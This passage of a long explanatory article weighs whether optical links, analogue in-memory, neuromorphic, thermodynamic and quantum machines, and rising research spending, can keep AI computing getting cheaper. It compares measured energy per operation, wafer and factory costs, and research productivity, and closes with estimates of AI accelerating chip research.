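A neural network also needs a nonlinear step between its layers, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Without it, any number of layers would reduce to a single matrix. Light beams pass through each other almost without effect, and silicon responds weakly to bright light, so most systems return to electronics after every layer and spend energy on conversion again. King and Leleu assume this step takes 10 picojoules in an optical machine and 3 on a GPU. Microsoft's analogue electronics are one possible solution. MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* describes another, a chip that itself performs all the key steps of a small network, including the nonlinear ones.

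Skalli and Brunner conclude that complete systems remain several orders of magnitude less efficient than researchers extrapolate from components. They still support long-term funding, citing an error-tolerant design that ran networks more than 100 layers deep. They would spend the money on much larger cores and better converters rather than ever-faster individual parts.

Lightmatter's processor uses about 2.4 picojoules per multiply-add, and a larger core could use less. If all of that energy went into inputs and outputs, E would be about 155 picojoules, near the pessimistic end of the estimates. The company's researchers say the design could grow to 512 by 512. At the same E, the energy per multiply-add would fall to 0.6 picojoules, which is less than both an H100 and Rubin use at 16 bits but still almost three times what Rubin uses at 8 bits. The real saving would be smaller, because the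 electronics that apply the weights grow with the area of the core.

### The missing price

Most papers on optical computing report speed and energy but no price. *What is next for LLMs?*, a review that considers the best optical systems far ahead of electronics, gives cost per square millimetre only in dollar signs, one for an Nvidia GPU and two for several of the optical systems. Prices are missing partly because most of the machines are prototypes, with no sales, production volumes or known yields. A price would also have to cover the lasers, converters, electronic chips and the work of aligning and packaging them, all of which a measurement of the optical core can leave out.

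Electricity is a small part of the cost of running an H100 GPU. An optical processor that used no energy, but cost as much to buy per operation, would therefore make computing only about 5 percent cheaper. To lower the price of computing substantially, it would also have to deliver more operations per dollar of hardware.

Lightmatter's processor is still far behind the H100. It would take about 15 of them to match the 16-bit speed of one H100, and together they would draw about 1,200 watts against the H100's 700. If an H100 sells for $26,000, each six-chip Lightmatter package would have to sell for about $1,700 just to offer the same speed per dollar. The package's four optical cores cover 1,400 square millimetres and perform 4.7 × 10¹⁰ operations a second per square millimetre. An H100 performs about 1.2 × 10¹², or 26 times as many. Lightmatter uses an older 12 nm process for its control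 circuits, which makes the silicon cheaper, but probably not by enough to make up for a 26-fold difference.

### Light between chips

Optical communication is much closer to market. Sending a bit by light takes about the same energy over a few centimetres as over many metres, because most of the energy goes into the conversions at each end, whereas an electrical wire loses more with every centimetre. Data centres have long used optical fibre between racks, and suppliers are now bringing the optics up to the processor. According to *Building What Comes Next*, Lightmatter showed four racks of production hardware in 2025, including a link that carries 16 colours of light in both directions. The company now concentrates on these products and describes its optical processor as research for the future. Nvidia and TSMC are also working on optical links, but not on optical arithmetic.

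Lightmatter's M1000, a base layer that connects the chips mounted on it, has a total optical bandwidth of 114 trillion bits, or about 14 trillion bytes, a second. A B200 can read 8 trillion bytes a second from its own memory. At such speeds, a group of chips can share data almost as if they were one large chip, and operators can spread a model over more chips before communication slows it down.

The gain in price-performance from better links depends on how long chips now wait for each other. If they spend 30 percent of their time waiting, links that removed the wait entirely would raise output by a factor of 1.43, or half a doubling. If the links also added 10 percent to the cost of the system, output per dollar would rise by a factor of 1.3. A chip that runs at a third of its peak speed could gain at most a factor of three from better links, and only if communication caused all of the lost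 time.

Faster links don't change the cost of the arithmetic. They also do little for data that travels only a few millimetres within a chip, because converting it to light costs more than it saves. They could reduce spending on memory, because chips that share data quickly need fewer duplicate copies of it. But each chip must still read the weights from ordinary electronic memory, which is already the largest component cost of an AI chip.

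## Can analogue, brain-like, thermodynamic or quantum machines extend the trend?

An optical computer, like a GPU, fetches a neural network's weights from memory. The brain has no separate memory. Each synapse, the connection between two neurons, stores information and applies it to the signals passing through it, as Perkowitz explains in *The physics of novel computation*. Neurons also save energy by firing only in response to events, and the whole brain runs on about 20 watts.

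Two kinds of experimental computer use features of the brain. Analogue in-memory chips do arithmetic where they store a neural network's weights, and neuromorphic (brain-like) chips stay idle until a signal arrives. Thermodynamic chips use the random motion of electrons, which ordinary chips spend energy to suppress. Quantum computers use states that interfere with one another like waves.

### The brain as a benchmark

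At 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, the brain's 20 watts would cost about a seventh of a cent an hour. The brain shows that a physical system can understand speech, make plans and control a body with very little energy. It is much weaker evidence about energy per operation, because neurons don't perform floating-point operations and any conversion depends on assumptions. Perkowitz puts the number of synapses at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The table shows the results of three ways of counting their operations.

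| Assumption | Operations per second | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ synapses, one signal a second, one operation per signal | 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹² |
| Kurzweil's count: 10¹⁴ connections, 200 calculations a second | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹⁵ synapses, one signal a second, 100 operations per signal | 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |

The estimates differ a thousandfold mainly because nobody knows how much of a synapse's chemistry a simulation would have to include. A simpler program might do the same job without simulating synapses, which would lower the figure further.

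Estimates of the brain's operations per joule range from below what Nvidia's Rubin achieves at 4 bits (1.8 × 10¹³) to near the central estimate of the CMOS limit at that precision (4.7 × 10¹⁵). If the lowest estimate is right, the brain is efficient because it needs few operations, and engineers would gain more by copying its algorithms than its hardware.

### Multiplying inside the memory

An analogue in-memory chip contains a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. The cell stores a weight as its conductance G, a measure of how easily current passes through it. The inputs arrive as voltages V on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is G × V, so the cell multiplies its weight by the input. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into a column wire add up:

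column current = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …

For example, cells of 2 and 5 microsiemens with inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts produce a total current of 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 microamps. A grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns does a million multiply-adds in one step without moving any weights. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026), a survey of physical neural networks, calls this way of adding currents thermodynamically "free".

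*SMART-AIMC* (2026) reports that most of the energy in an analogue array goes to the converters that turn column currents into digital numbers, and that the converters' energy use grows exponentially with resolution. The exact sum of 1,024 products of 4-bit numbers takes 18 bits, 8 for each product and 10 more for the sum. Designers therefore choose coarser converters and accept rounding errors. *SMART-AIMC* proposes using finer resolution only for the parts of a language model that need it most.

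The same paper estimates that analogue addition is about ten times as energy-efficient as digital addition. If arithmetic uses half of a machine's energy, making arithmetic ten times as efficient cuts the machine's total energy use by a factor of only 1.8.

Noise is another problem, because a cell never takes exactly the intended conductance. The conductance can also drift. In phase-change memory, which stores a weight in the structure of a glass-like material, conductance typically falls as a small power of time. With an exponent of 0.05, a cell's conductance a day after programming is 57 percent of what it was after one second. The chip can correct an even decline by rescaling its outputs, but some cells drift faster than others. Designs that add charge on metal capacitors are more accurate. The converter limits their precision more than the array does, according to *IMC-CLINIC* (2026).

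In language models that write one token at a time, an error in one token affects all the later ones. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, tested an alternative, the diffusion language model, which starts with a masked passage and fills it in over several rounds. In tests that included measurements on a cluster of 16 flash-memory chips, diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in their weights as one-token-at-a-time models, because they could put off choosing a token until more of the surrounding text was clear.

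The hardest problem is capacity. *IMC-CLINIC* notes that analogue arrays are too small to hold a modern language model, so the machine must keep streaming in weights from other memory. The arrays still save energy on arithmetic, but the streaming loses much of the benefit of computing in place. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes a denser flash-based design with 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, a model with a trillion weights would cover about 0.2 square metres, or three silicon wafers. By the figures Wright and colleagues used for their glass computer, ordinary flash that only stores data is roughly 800 times denser.

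*3D-NAND-CIM* cites an earlier test circuit with resistive memory that performs 2.1 × 10¹³ 8-bit operations per joule. That is 2.3 times Rubin's figure, but it covers only the array and its converters, while Rubin's covers a complete chip. The paper also cites a fully digital in-memory circuit rated at 4.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, probably at its lowest precision of one bit. Designers can therefore get some of the benefit of computing in memory without analogue noise.

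Analogue arrays are well suited to running trained models, whose weights stay the same for months. They are poorly suited to training, which repeatedly changes every weight by tiny amounts. Fischer and colleagues explain that engineers often train a digital copy of the device and then transfer the weights, but the copy never matches the device exactly, so each chip may need its own calibration. Analogue arrays are also poorly suited to attention, the step in which a language model compares tokens with one another, because the numbers to be multiplied change with every conversation.

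### Chips that wait for events

In a neuromorphic chip, each artificial neuron typically keeps a running total of its inputs and sends a signal only when the total crosses a threshold. Suppose a layer has a million weights connecting 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs. If 5 percent of the inputs are active, the chip uses only 50,000 of the weights, a twentyfold saving. If half are active, the saving is at most twofold, and the work of sending each signal separately can cancel it.

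Intel's Loihi 2 is a digital chip of this kind. According to *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), it has 120 cores and stores each weight in 8 bits. The largest system joins 1,152 chips and holds up to 128 billion weights, an eighth of a trillion-weight model. Perkowitz says this work achieved three times the throughput of a standard GPU using half the energy.

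Tests on matched tasks give mixed results. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) compared Loihi 2 with a GPU for steering a robot. Loihi 2 used 12.3 percent of the GPU's dynamic energy, which excludes idle power, and made decisions more than twice as fast. But it steered less accurately, with errors 8 centimetres and 9 degrees larger than the GPU's when the robot moved to random positions. The paper describes Loihi 2 as about 20 times more energy-efficient, but that figure is based on energy multiplied by delay. In dynamic energy alone, the saving is about eightfold.

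Another task is to find a compact description of an image. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) reports that Loihi 2 used less dynamic energy than a GPU on this task in every setting, but that the GPU was often much faster.

*Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) found that larger batches can also cut a small GPU's energy per sample by a factor of up to 20. Data centres can form these batches by grouping requests from many users, but a robot has to respond to each input as it arrives. Loihi 2's advantage is therefore likely to be greatest in robots and sensors, which account for little of the spending on AI chips.

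IBM's NorthPole chip places memory close to processing, as the brain does, but doesn't use spikes. IBM ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 of these chips, with all the weights stored on the chips. The system generated 28,356 tokens a second at 672 watts, which is 24 millijoules per token, and each user waited less than a millisecond for each token. IBM calculated that it was about 73 times as energy-efficient as the GPU with the shortest delay in the comparison, although NorthPole is made with an older 12 nm process.

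NorthPole's result is the strongest measured against GPUs on a language task, but it applies to small models and fast responses. At two operations per weight, NorthPole performed about 2.5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, less than a fifth of an H100's peak. It still beat GPUs because they run far below their peak when they serve few users at a time. At the same number of weights per chip, a trillion-weight model would need more than 5,000 NorthPole chips. NorthPole is also an ordinary digital CMOS chip, so it will face the same transistor and wiring limits as GPUs.

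### Drawing samples from noise

Generative AI models draw samples, which means that they choose outputs at random with the right probabilities. A GPU calculates the probabilities and then uses a program to produce numbers that look random. A probabilistic chip builds the randomness into its circuits. Its basic part is the p-bit, which keeps switching between −1 and +1. If the combined push from its neighbours is I, the chance of +1 is

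P(+1) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2I))

With no push, the p-bit takes the value +1 half the time. With a push of 1, it does so about 88 percent of the time. After many updates, a network of p-bits visits each pattern with a probability proportional to e^(−E), where E is the pattern's energy, which depends on the weights. Training gives low energies to patterns that resemble real data, so the network tends to produce plausible images. Gases and magnets settle into the same kind of distribution when heat jostles them, as *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) explains.

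Engineers can also use thermal noise to invert a matrix, A. They couple several circuits so that A determines the energy stored at each combination of voltages. Noise makes the voltages fluctuate, and the way they vary together gives the inverse of A. For a single circuit with A = 4, the variance is a quarter, in suitable units. The answer is an average, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many samples, just as it takes four times as much light in an optical machine.

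Two start-ups, Extropic and Normal Computing, lead this work. The table separates what they have measured from what they have estimated.

| Company | Measured on hardware | Simulated, estimated or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Extropic | a circuit that produces random bits with adjustable odds | 10,000 times less energy than a GPU for small black-and-white images; 14 to 139 times less for most of a small language model |
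| Normal Computing | matrix inversion on an eight-cell prototype; small images on the CN101 chip | 1,000 times better energy efficiency |

Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, describe Extropic's random-bit circuit, which uses only ordinary transistors and produces a fresh bit about every 100 nanoseconds. The 10,000-fold figure comes from a GPU simulation of a larger machine combined with a model of its energy use. The simulated machine makes an image in up to eight stages, each with 250 rounds of updates on a 70 by 70 grid. At 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per update, the energy per image is

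8 × 250 × 4,900 × 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸ joules

The comparison favours the GPU, since it assumes the maker's advertised efficiency. But the task is tiny, and Jelinčič and colleagues do not expect the design to handle complex data alone. For small colour images, they paired it with a conventional neural network, which could then be about a tenth of its usual size.

Extropic has since designed a larger chip, Z1, with 269,568 p-bits, each connected to 16 others. In *From One to One Billion* (2026), the company puts Z1's power at under one watt and promises early access in 2027. It had sent the design for manufacture by summer 2026, so it based its estimates for Z1 on experiments with an earlier chip. Its compiler demonstrations in *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) also ran in software.

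Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) gives the most relevant estimate for AI costs. It describes a small language model that runs partly on Z1 and partly on a conventional programmable chip. Extropic expects this combined system to use 0.29 microjoules per token, compared with 4.1 for an H100 at peak speed and 40.9 for one at a tenth of peak. For the layers that run on Z1 alone, it estimates that an H100 at peak speed would use 468 times as much energy.

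Most of that advantage comes from how Extropic counts the work. Each output in the Z1 model depends on only four inputs, and Z1 averages 32 samples to calculate it. At 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per sample, Z1's share of the energy pays for about 168,000 multiplications and additions per token at most. The H100 figure covers 23 million, because Extropic assumes that the GPU also processes all the missing connections as if they were there:

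468 ≈ 137 (fewer operations) × 3.4 (less energy per operation)

Part of the factor of 137 is real, because GPUs handle scattered connections badly. But a buyer could run a smaller model with all its connections in place, and Extropic's own experiments suggest that such models learn more from each operation. Z1 is projected to use 0.052 picojoules per operation, almost the same as Rubin's 0.056 at 4 bits.

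Both energy figures in the comparison also exclude the final layer, which scores every possible next token. Running that layer on the programmable chip would raise the total from 0.29 to 136 microjoules per token. Extropic suggests that a GPU or another accelerator could run it instead, and acknowledges that an H100 would be far more efficient if it served many users at once.

One measured result for probabilistic computing is much more modest. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (Aadit, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine built from 18 programmable chips that makes a trillion updates a second. The machine used 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy than a GPU to search for low-energy states of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. It generates randomness with digital circuits rather than thermal noise, so the saving comes from keeping the weights beside the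 p-bits. A smaller version with six chips used about 65 picojoules per update at its fastest setting, 5,000 times Extropic's estimate for Z1. Custom chips are much more efficient than programmable ones, but nobody has yet shown that switching to them can cut energy use 5,000-fold.

Normal Computing has run complete generative models on its CN101 chips. Coles (2026), in *AI Inference Needs New Hardware*, reports that one chip generated handwritten digits and that six together generated small colour images close to those of a conventional program. The six chips worked on all 100 layers of the image model at once, which took 62 times fewer clock cycles than working through the layers in order. This compares two ways of using CN101, and Coles does not compare the chip's energy use with a GPU's. The thousandfold gain is a target, and ARIA, the British agency that helps to fund the work, says in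 *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) that it remains unclear how far the approach can scale.

Other machines settle into an answer instead of sampling. Researchers in Hong Kong and Zhejiang built a memristor chip with 96 variables that divides a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The fastest result, one microsecond, came from a simulation of a larger circuit, according to GeekRadar's *A 96-variable chip tackles a network puzzle by letting its voltages settle* (2026).

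Sampling is only a small part of the work in today's language models. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token does about 200 billion operations to calculate the probabilities, and then makes one random choice. Thermodynamic chips could do much more of the work in image and video generation, where noise enters at many steps. They could also do more if developers adopted models designed for them, but Coles argues that the need for new models puts users off p-bits. Normal is now working on language models too, and plans to combine its approach with analogue computing in memory.

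### Why quantum speed-ups rarely apply

A quantum bit, or qubit, can combine 0 and 1, with a number called an amplitude for each. Describing 50 qubits takes 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, or about 10¹⁵. But measuring them gives just 50 ordinary bits, chosen at random with probabilities set by the amplitudes. A quantum algorithm helps only if it makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel while those of right answers reinforce each other.

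A large quantum speedup requires a problem with a suitable structure. Factoring large numbers qualifies because it reduces to finding a hidden repeating pattern. Simulating molecules is also promising because molecules themselves obey quantum rules. For such problems, the advantage over the best known ordinary methods can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for running a trained neural network. The quantum computer would also have to load the network's weights, and reading each weight already takes about as many steps as multiplying by it.

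For many other problems, the best known quantum method gives a quadratic speed-up. Grover's algorithm, for example, finds one item among N in about √N steps. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020) explains that this is rarely enough, because error correction makes every operation extremely slow. Qubits make frequent errors, so a reliable computer must spread each qubit of data over many physical qubits and check them constantly.

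Suppose a GPU performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and an error-corrected quantum computer performs 10,000. Checking one option takes *w* operations on either machine. The two finish together when

N × w ÷ 10¹⁵ = √N × w ÷ 10⁴, so √N = 10¹¹

The quantum computer then needs 10¹¹ steps. If each check takes a single operation, that is 10⁷ seconds, or about four months. Harder checks and more GPUs push the break-even point much further away. The last row uses a quartic speed-up, which reduces N steps to the fourth root of N.

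| Speed-up | Operations per check | GPUs | Running time at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 | 1 | 4 months |
| Quadratic | 1,000 | 1 | 320 years |
| Quadratic | 1,000 | 1,000 | 320,000 years |
| Quartic | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.3 hours |

*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023) gave a more detailed version of this calculation, with assumptions that favoured the quantum computer. With even one floating-point operation per check, the quantum computer would take several months to break even. It could break even within two weeks only if each check used at most 68 simple logical operations, which is too few for any serious application. The survey *Quantum algorithms* (2023) also considers quadratic speed-ups unlikely to be useful by themselves unless the overhead of error correction falls greatly, and notes that the ordinary computing needed for error correction can cancel the advantage.

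*Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) finds that ordinary chips mine Bitcoin faster and more cheaply than quantum computers would. Mining should suit quantum computers, because it consists of trying numbers until one passes a fixed test. Coles, who led a quantum computing team at Los Alamos National Laboratory before joining Normal, writes that ten years of early quantum machines have had no commercial impact in chemistry, optimisation or finance. Coles now works on a competing technology, but the calculations support the same judgement for general computing. Quantum computers may eventually supply chemical data for training AI models, but this would not make the models themselves cheaper to run.

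### How the machines compare

The table gives NorthPole its own row, because it differs so much from Loihi 2.

| Machine | Best measured energy result | Precision | Programmability | Density | Evidence of lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogue in-memory | 2.3 times Rubin's operations per joule, for the array alone | up to about 8 bits, with noise and drift | runs trained networks after calibration | 4.8 million weights per mm² | none |
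| Loihi 2 | an eighth of a GPU's dynamic energy in robot control | 8-bit weights | best with networks that are mostly inactive | 128 billion weights on 1,152 chips | none |
| NorthPole | 73 times a GPU's efficiency at short delays | 8 bits or fewer | runs standard networks that fit on the chips | 3 billion weights on 16 chips | none |
| Thermodynamic or probabilistic | a fourth to a fifth of a GPU's energy on spin glasses | each extra bit takes four times as many samples | p-bits need specially designed models | about 270,000 p-bits on a Z1 chip | none |
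| Quantum | no advantage on general AI work | reliable only with error correction | only for problems with the right structure | many physical qubits for each reliable one | none |

Fischer and colleagues found a similar pattern across a wider range of materials, including chemical and mechanical ones: none was best on every measure.

As with optical processors, lower energy use alone would not make computing much cheaper. Even the eightfold energy saving in the robot test would cut the total cost of using an H100 by little more than 4 percent.

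Replacing expensive memory with analogue flash could save more. The high-bandwidth memory in an Nvidia B200 costs about $2,900, by Epoch AI's estimate, and its 192 gigabytes hold 384 billion 4-bit weights. At 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, an analogue flash array holding as many would cover slightly more than one 300-millimetre wafer. The array would also do most of the multiplication, but each conversation's stored context would still need memory that the chip can rewrite quickly. The array would cost less than the memory it replaced if finished wafers cost less than about $2,600 each. That is roughly an eighth of the estimated price of a "3 nm" wafer, but flash memory does not need such an advanced process.

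## Can money and research effort keep buying improvements?

Every machine that might replace the GPU needs years more research, and silicon needs more research each year just to keep improving. Kurzweil's model of accelerating progress assumes that research keeps yielding steady returns. The chip industry is a good test of that assumption because transistors are easy to count and most large chip companies publish their research spending.

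### Eighteen times as many researchers

As the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. They start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Transistor counts that double every two years have a logarithmic growth rate of 35 percent a year. If researchers had stayed as productive as they were in 1971, having 18 times as many of them would have made the counts grow 18 times faster. The growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, an average decline of 6.8 percent a year.

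To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers and divided the total by the average income of male US graduates. If graduates earn $50,000 on average, a company that spends $100 million counts as 2,000 researchers, even if part of the money pays for equipment. The result depends on which spending they include.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Effort doubled every |
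|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18 times | 10.3 years |
| Weighted by each company's share of semiconductor patents | 8 times | 14.5 years |
| Broad, with less weight on conglomerates | 26 times | 9.1 years |
| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347 times | 5.1 years |

The Intel figure is extreme because the company was tiny in 1971, with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending.

On the main estimate, research effort doubled about four times while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. If that ratio holds, transistor counts could keep growing at the same pace until 2100 only with about 145 times as many researchers as today.

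The blog Nintil discusses a version of the growth equation in which progress itself makes further progress harder:

growth rate = α × A^(−β) × number of researchers

Here A is the number of transistors on a chip, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The historical data imply that β is about 0.2. If the number of researchers stopped growing, then even without a physical limit, this equation would give 3.8 doublings in the first decade instead of five, 2.5 in the second and 1.9 in the third.

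### Is the 18-fold figure right?

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show that a few assumptions could reverse the result. They start from the eightfold estimate and halve it because many semiconductor patents now cover things like solar cells and sensors. They then divide it by four in case the most talented people have moved to software, and halve it again in case large, old companies have become slower. That leaves half as many effective researchers as in 1971. The exercise is hypothetical, and they consider it very unlikely that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant.

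The last adjustment doesn't matter much for the price of computing, because slower companies would still make each doubling cost more. The first adjustments are more relevant, but they would have to be very large. Clancy calculates in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that the share of chip research aimed at density would have had to fall from 100 percent to about 5 percent to explain the whole 18-fold rise.

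Guzey and colleagues also object to measuring ideas by percentage growth. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose 64,000-fold over the same period. This is a fair criticism of the paper's title, and Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But forecasts of computing prices depend on the answer to that question.

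To test whether Intel's heavy spending had distorted the result, Nintil counted only TSMC and the makers of chip-making equipment. Their research effort rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, doubling every 6.6 years, faster than in the main estimate. Part of that rise probably reflects TSMC taking over manufacturing that other companies used to do themselves.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the wider claim that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, they found that US companies now produce more patents for a given amount of research, but grow more slowly for a given number of patents. This does little to weaken the result for chips, where researchers can count transistors directly instead of relying on patents.

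Better organisation has sometimes sped up improvement. In the early 1990s, a US research consortium began coordinating the many technologies that each new generation of chip manufacturing needs. Flamm credits this effort, which later became international, with helping to shorten the time between generations from three years to two. The two-year cycle ended in 2014, the last year in Bloom and colleagues' data. If research spending has kept growing since then, research productivity has probably fallen further.

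### What a leading-edge factory costs

A chip factory cost about $4 million in the late 1960s and early 1970s ($31 million in 2024 dollars), according to an article reposted on SemiWiki. A modern one costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more. Machines make up 70 to 80 percent of the total, Quartz (2026) reports. The industry calls the rise in factory costs Rock's law, after Arthur Rock, an Intel board member who said the cost of a factory would double every four years. Conversable Economist (2025) notes that this is slower than the improvement in chips.

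After inflation, the doubling time for factory costs has been closer to six years. Even at that rate, a $20 billion factory would cost about $320 billion in today's money by 2050.

Moving to larger wafers used to offset these costs, but the industry last did so in about 2002, when it adopted wafers 300 millimetres wide. According to Flamm, it had planned to introduce 450-millimetre wafers, with 2.25 times the area, at the 22 nm node but never did.

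Bajarin estimates that the capacity to make 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for TSMC's N5 process and costs $28 billion to $30 billion for N2 and A16. Spread over five years of full production, the cost rises from about $5,300 to about $9,700 a wafer. One reason is that factories can reuse less of their old equipment. They reused 60 to 70 percent of it at the last major transition, but gate-all-around transistors and backside power make much of it obsolete.

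Bajarin argues that demand for AI chips now funds new manufacturing processes even though they no longer make transistors cheaper. Buyers of AI chips care about how much text or revenue a whole system produces per dollar, so they will pay more for a faster or more efficient chip. The argument fits Nvidia's B200, because the silicon that does its arithmetic is a small part of the price. Products with thinner margins may have to stay on older processes.

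TSMC is spending as if this demand will last. In July 2026 it raised its planned capital spending for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, with 70 to 80 percent for advanced processes, according to Tom's Hardware. It also announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which Fortune (2026) reports will probably pay for four more factories, mostly for "2 nm" and newer processes.

Much of this money buys more factories, which increases the supply of chips without making each one better. The amount invested also depends on sales. TSMC typically invests 30 to 50 percent of its revenue, so a fall in AI spending would leave it with less money for new processes just as they become more expensive.

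### Specialised chips pull away

Better general-purpose processors, or CPUs, used to attract more buyers, whose money paid for the next improvement. Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argue in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021) that this cycle has reversed. As CPUs improve more slowly, people replace them less often and some users switch to specialised chips, which leaves less money to improve CPUs.

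Designing a specialised chip and preparing to manufacture it on a leading process cost about $80 million in 2018, and the maker has to recover that money from a smaller market than CPUs have. When CPUs improved by 48 percent a year, a buyer could often match a specialised chip's speed by waiting for a faster CPU. From 2008 to 2013, CPUs improved by only 8 percent a year, so waiting gained much less. The table shows how many specialised chips a maker would need to produce to recover its investment.

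| Speed advantage over a CPU | CPUs improve 48% a year | CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

Neural networks suit specialised chips unusually well, unlike databases. Scientists with rare or changing calculations may never need enough chips to justify a special design. AI chips could therefore improve rapidly even while progress in ordinary computing slows.

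Thompson and Spanuth also expected the money for new processes to run short. The fixed costs of leading-edge manufacturing were rising 13 percent a year, while the chip market grew only 5 percent. Manufacturers could cover the difference only by taking over the business of competitors that dropped out, and the number of companies with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by 2014–2016. If those trends had continued, the market would have become too small to support more than one such company sometime between 2026 and 2032.

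They presented this as a reason the trends had to change, and AI has changed one of them. Specialised chips now attract the kind of spending that once paid for better CPUs. That has delayed the funding problem, but it hasn't made transistors shrink as fast as they once did.

### The hurdle for a new technology

A rival to silicon has to beat the chips that will be on sale when it is ready, which will be better than today's. If standard chips double in price-performance every two years and the rival takes eight years to reach the market, they will have improved by a factor of

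2^(8/2) = 16

The rival technology's designers must therefore aim for 16 times the price-performance of today's best chip to match silicon by the time they finish. If they finish two years late, the target rises to 32 times. The table shows how this target depends on how fast silicon improves and how long the rival takes to develop.

| Standard chips double every | Ready in 5 years | Ready in 8 years | Ready in 15 years |
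|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years, like AI chips since 2023 | 8 times | 26 times | 450 times |
| 2 years | 6 times | 16 times | 180 times |
| 2.5 years, like GPUs from 2006 to 2021 | 4 times | 9 times | 64 times |
| 7 years, like density in imec's roadmap | 1.6 times | 2.2 times | 4.4 times |
| Never | none | none | none |

Fifteen years is a realistic wait for some technologies, such as transistors made from two-dimensional materials, which imec's roadmap places in the 2040s.

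These figures assume that the rival cannot use any of silicon's improvements, but it can often use some. Of the 37-fold gain in price-performance between Nvidia's P100 and GB300, only a factor of 2.5 came from more transistors per dollar. A rival that could adopt all the other improvements would have had to match only that 2.5-fold gain over nine years. An otherwise ordinary chip with a new kind of transistor comes closest to this. An optical or analogue computer can copy much less, and shorter numbers help its digital competitors too.

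Software, yield and supply chains raise the hurdle. Suppose programs for the new machine reach half the share of peak speed that programs for standard chips do. Suppose also that only 50 percent of its chips work, compared with 80 percent for silicon, and that small orders make its wafers cost 1.5 times as much. The machine must then be designed to be

16 × 2 × 1.6 × 1.5 ≈ 77

times better than today's chips. If silicon stopped improving, the same machine would need an advantage of only 4.8 times. Its makers would also have time to fix the software and raise the yield.

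But Cotra estimates that silicon could still get cheaper by a factor of about eight after it stops getting better. A rival technology would have to beat those lower prices too, and it would need years of funding before it had any sales.

Splitting Infinity points out that most analogue computing companies have failed or switched to digital logic, and that optical start-ups have moved from processors to communication links. This is good evidence that analogue and optical processors have not been able to compete with digital chips so far, but weaker evidence about a future in which silicon has stalled, because those companies were competing with chips that improved every year.

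### Could AI do the research?

People alone are unlikely to provide 145 times as much research effort, but AI might. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, consider what would happen if AI did all the thinking work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Better chips would run more and better AIs, which would design still better chips. All three work with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

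The growth equation with β shows when this feedback would speed up. Let A now stand for price-performance, and suppose that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to it. The equation becomes

growth rate = constant × A^(1−β)

If β is less than 1, each doubling arrives faster than the one before. Davidson and colleagues estimate that each past doubling of hardware research produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, or a β of about 0.2. They expect lower returns from thinking work alone, and also as chips approach physical limits. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation, they estimate about a 65 percent chance that the feedback through chip technology could speed itself up.

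The past return probably overstates what adding researchers alone would achieve, because it also reflects spending on laboratories and equipment. There may also be little room left for improvement. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips could improve about a hundredfold within the current type of technology, or about a millionfold if engineers found a way to approach the Landauer limit. A hundredfold gain is 6.6 doublings, so AI that achieved one doubling a year would reach that limit in less than seven years. Faster research on silicon would then only bring its limits sooner, unless AI also found a successor.

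Chip designers already use AI. Splitting Infinity cites a Google system for arranging circuits that shortened the wires on one of the company's AI chips by 6.2 percent. Shorter wires save energy, but electricity is only about 5 percent of the cost of using an H100, so a similar improvement to that chip would reduce the total cost by at most 0.3 percent. Such a system may help more by making design faster.

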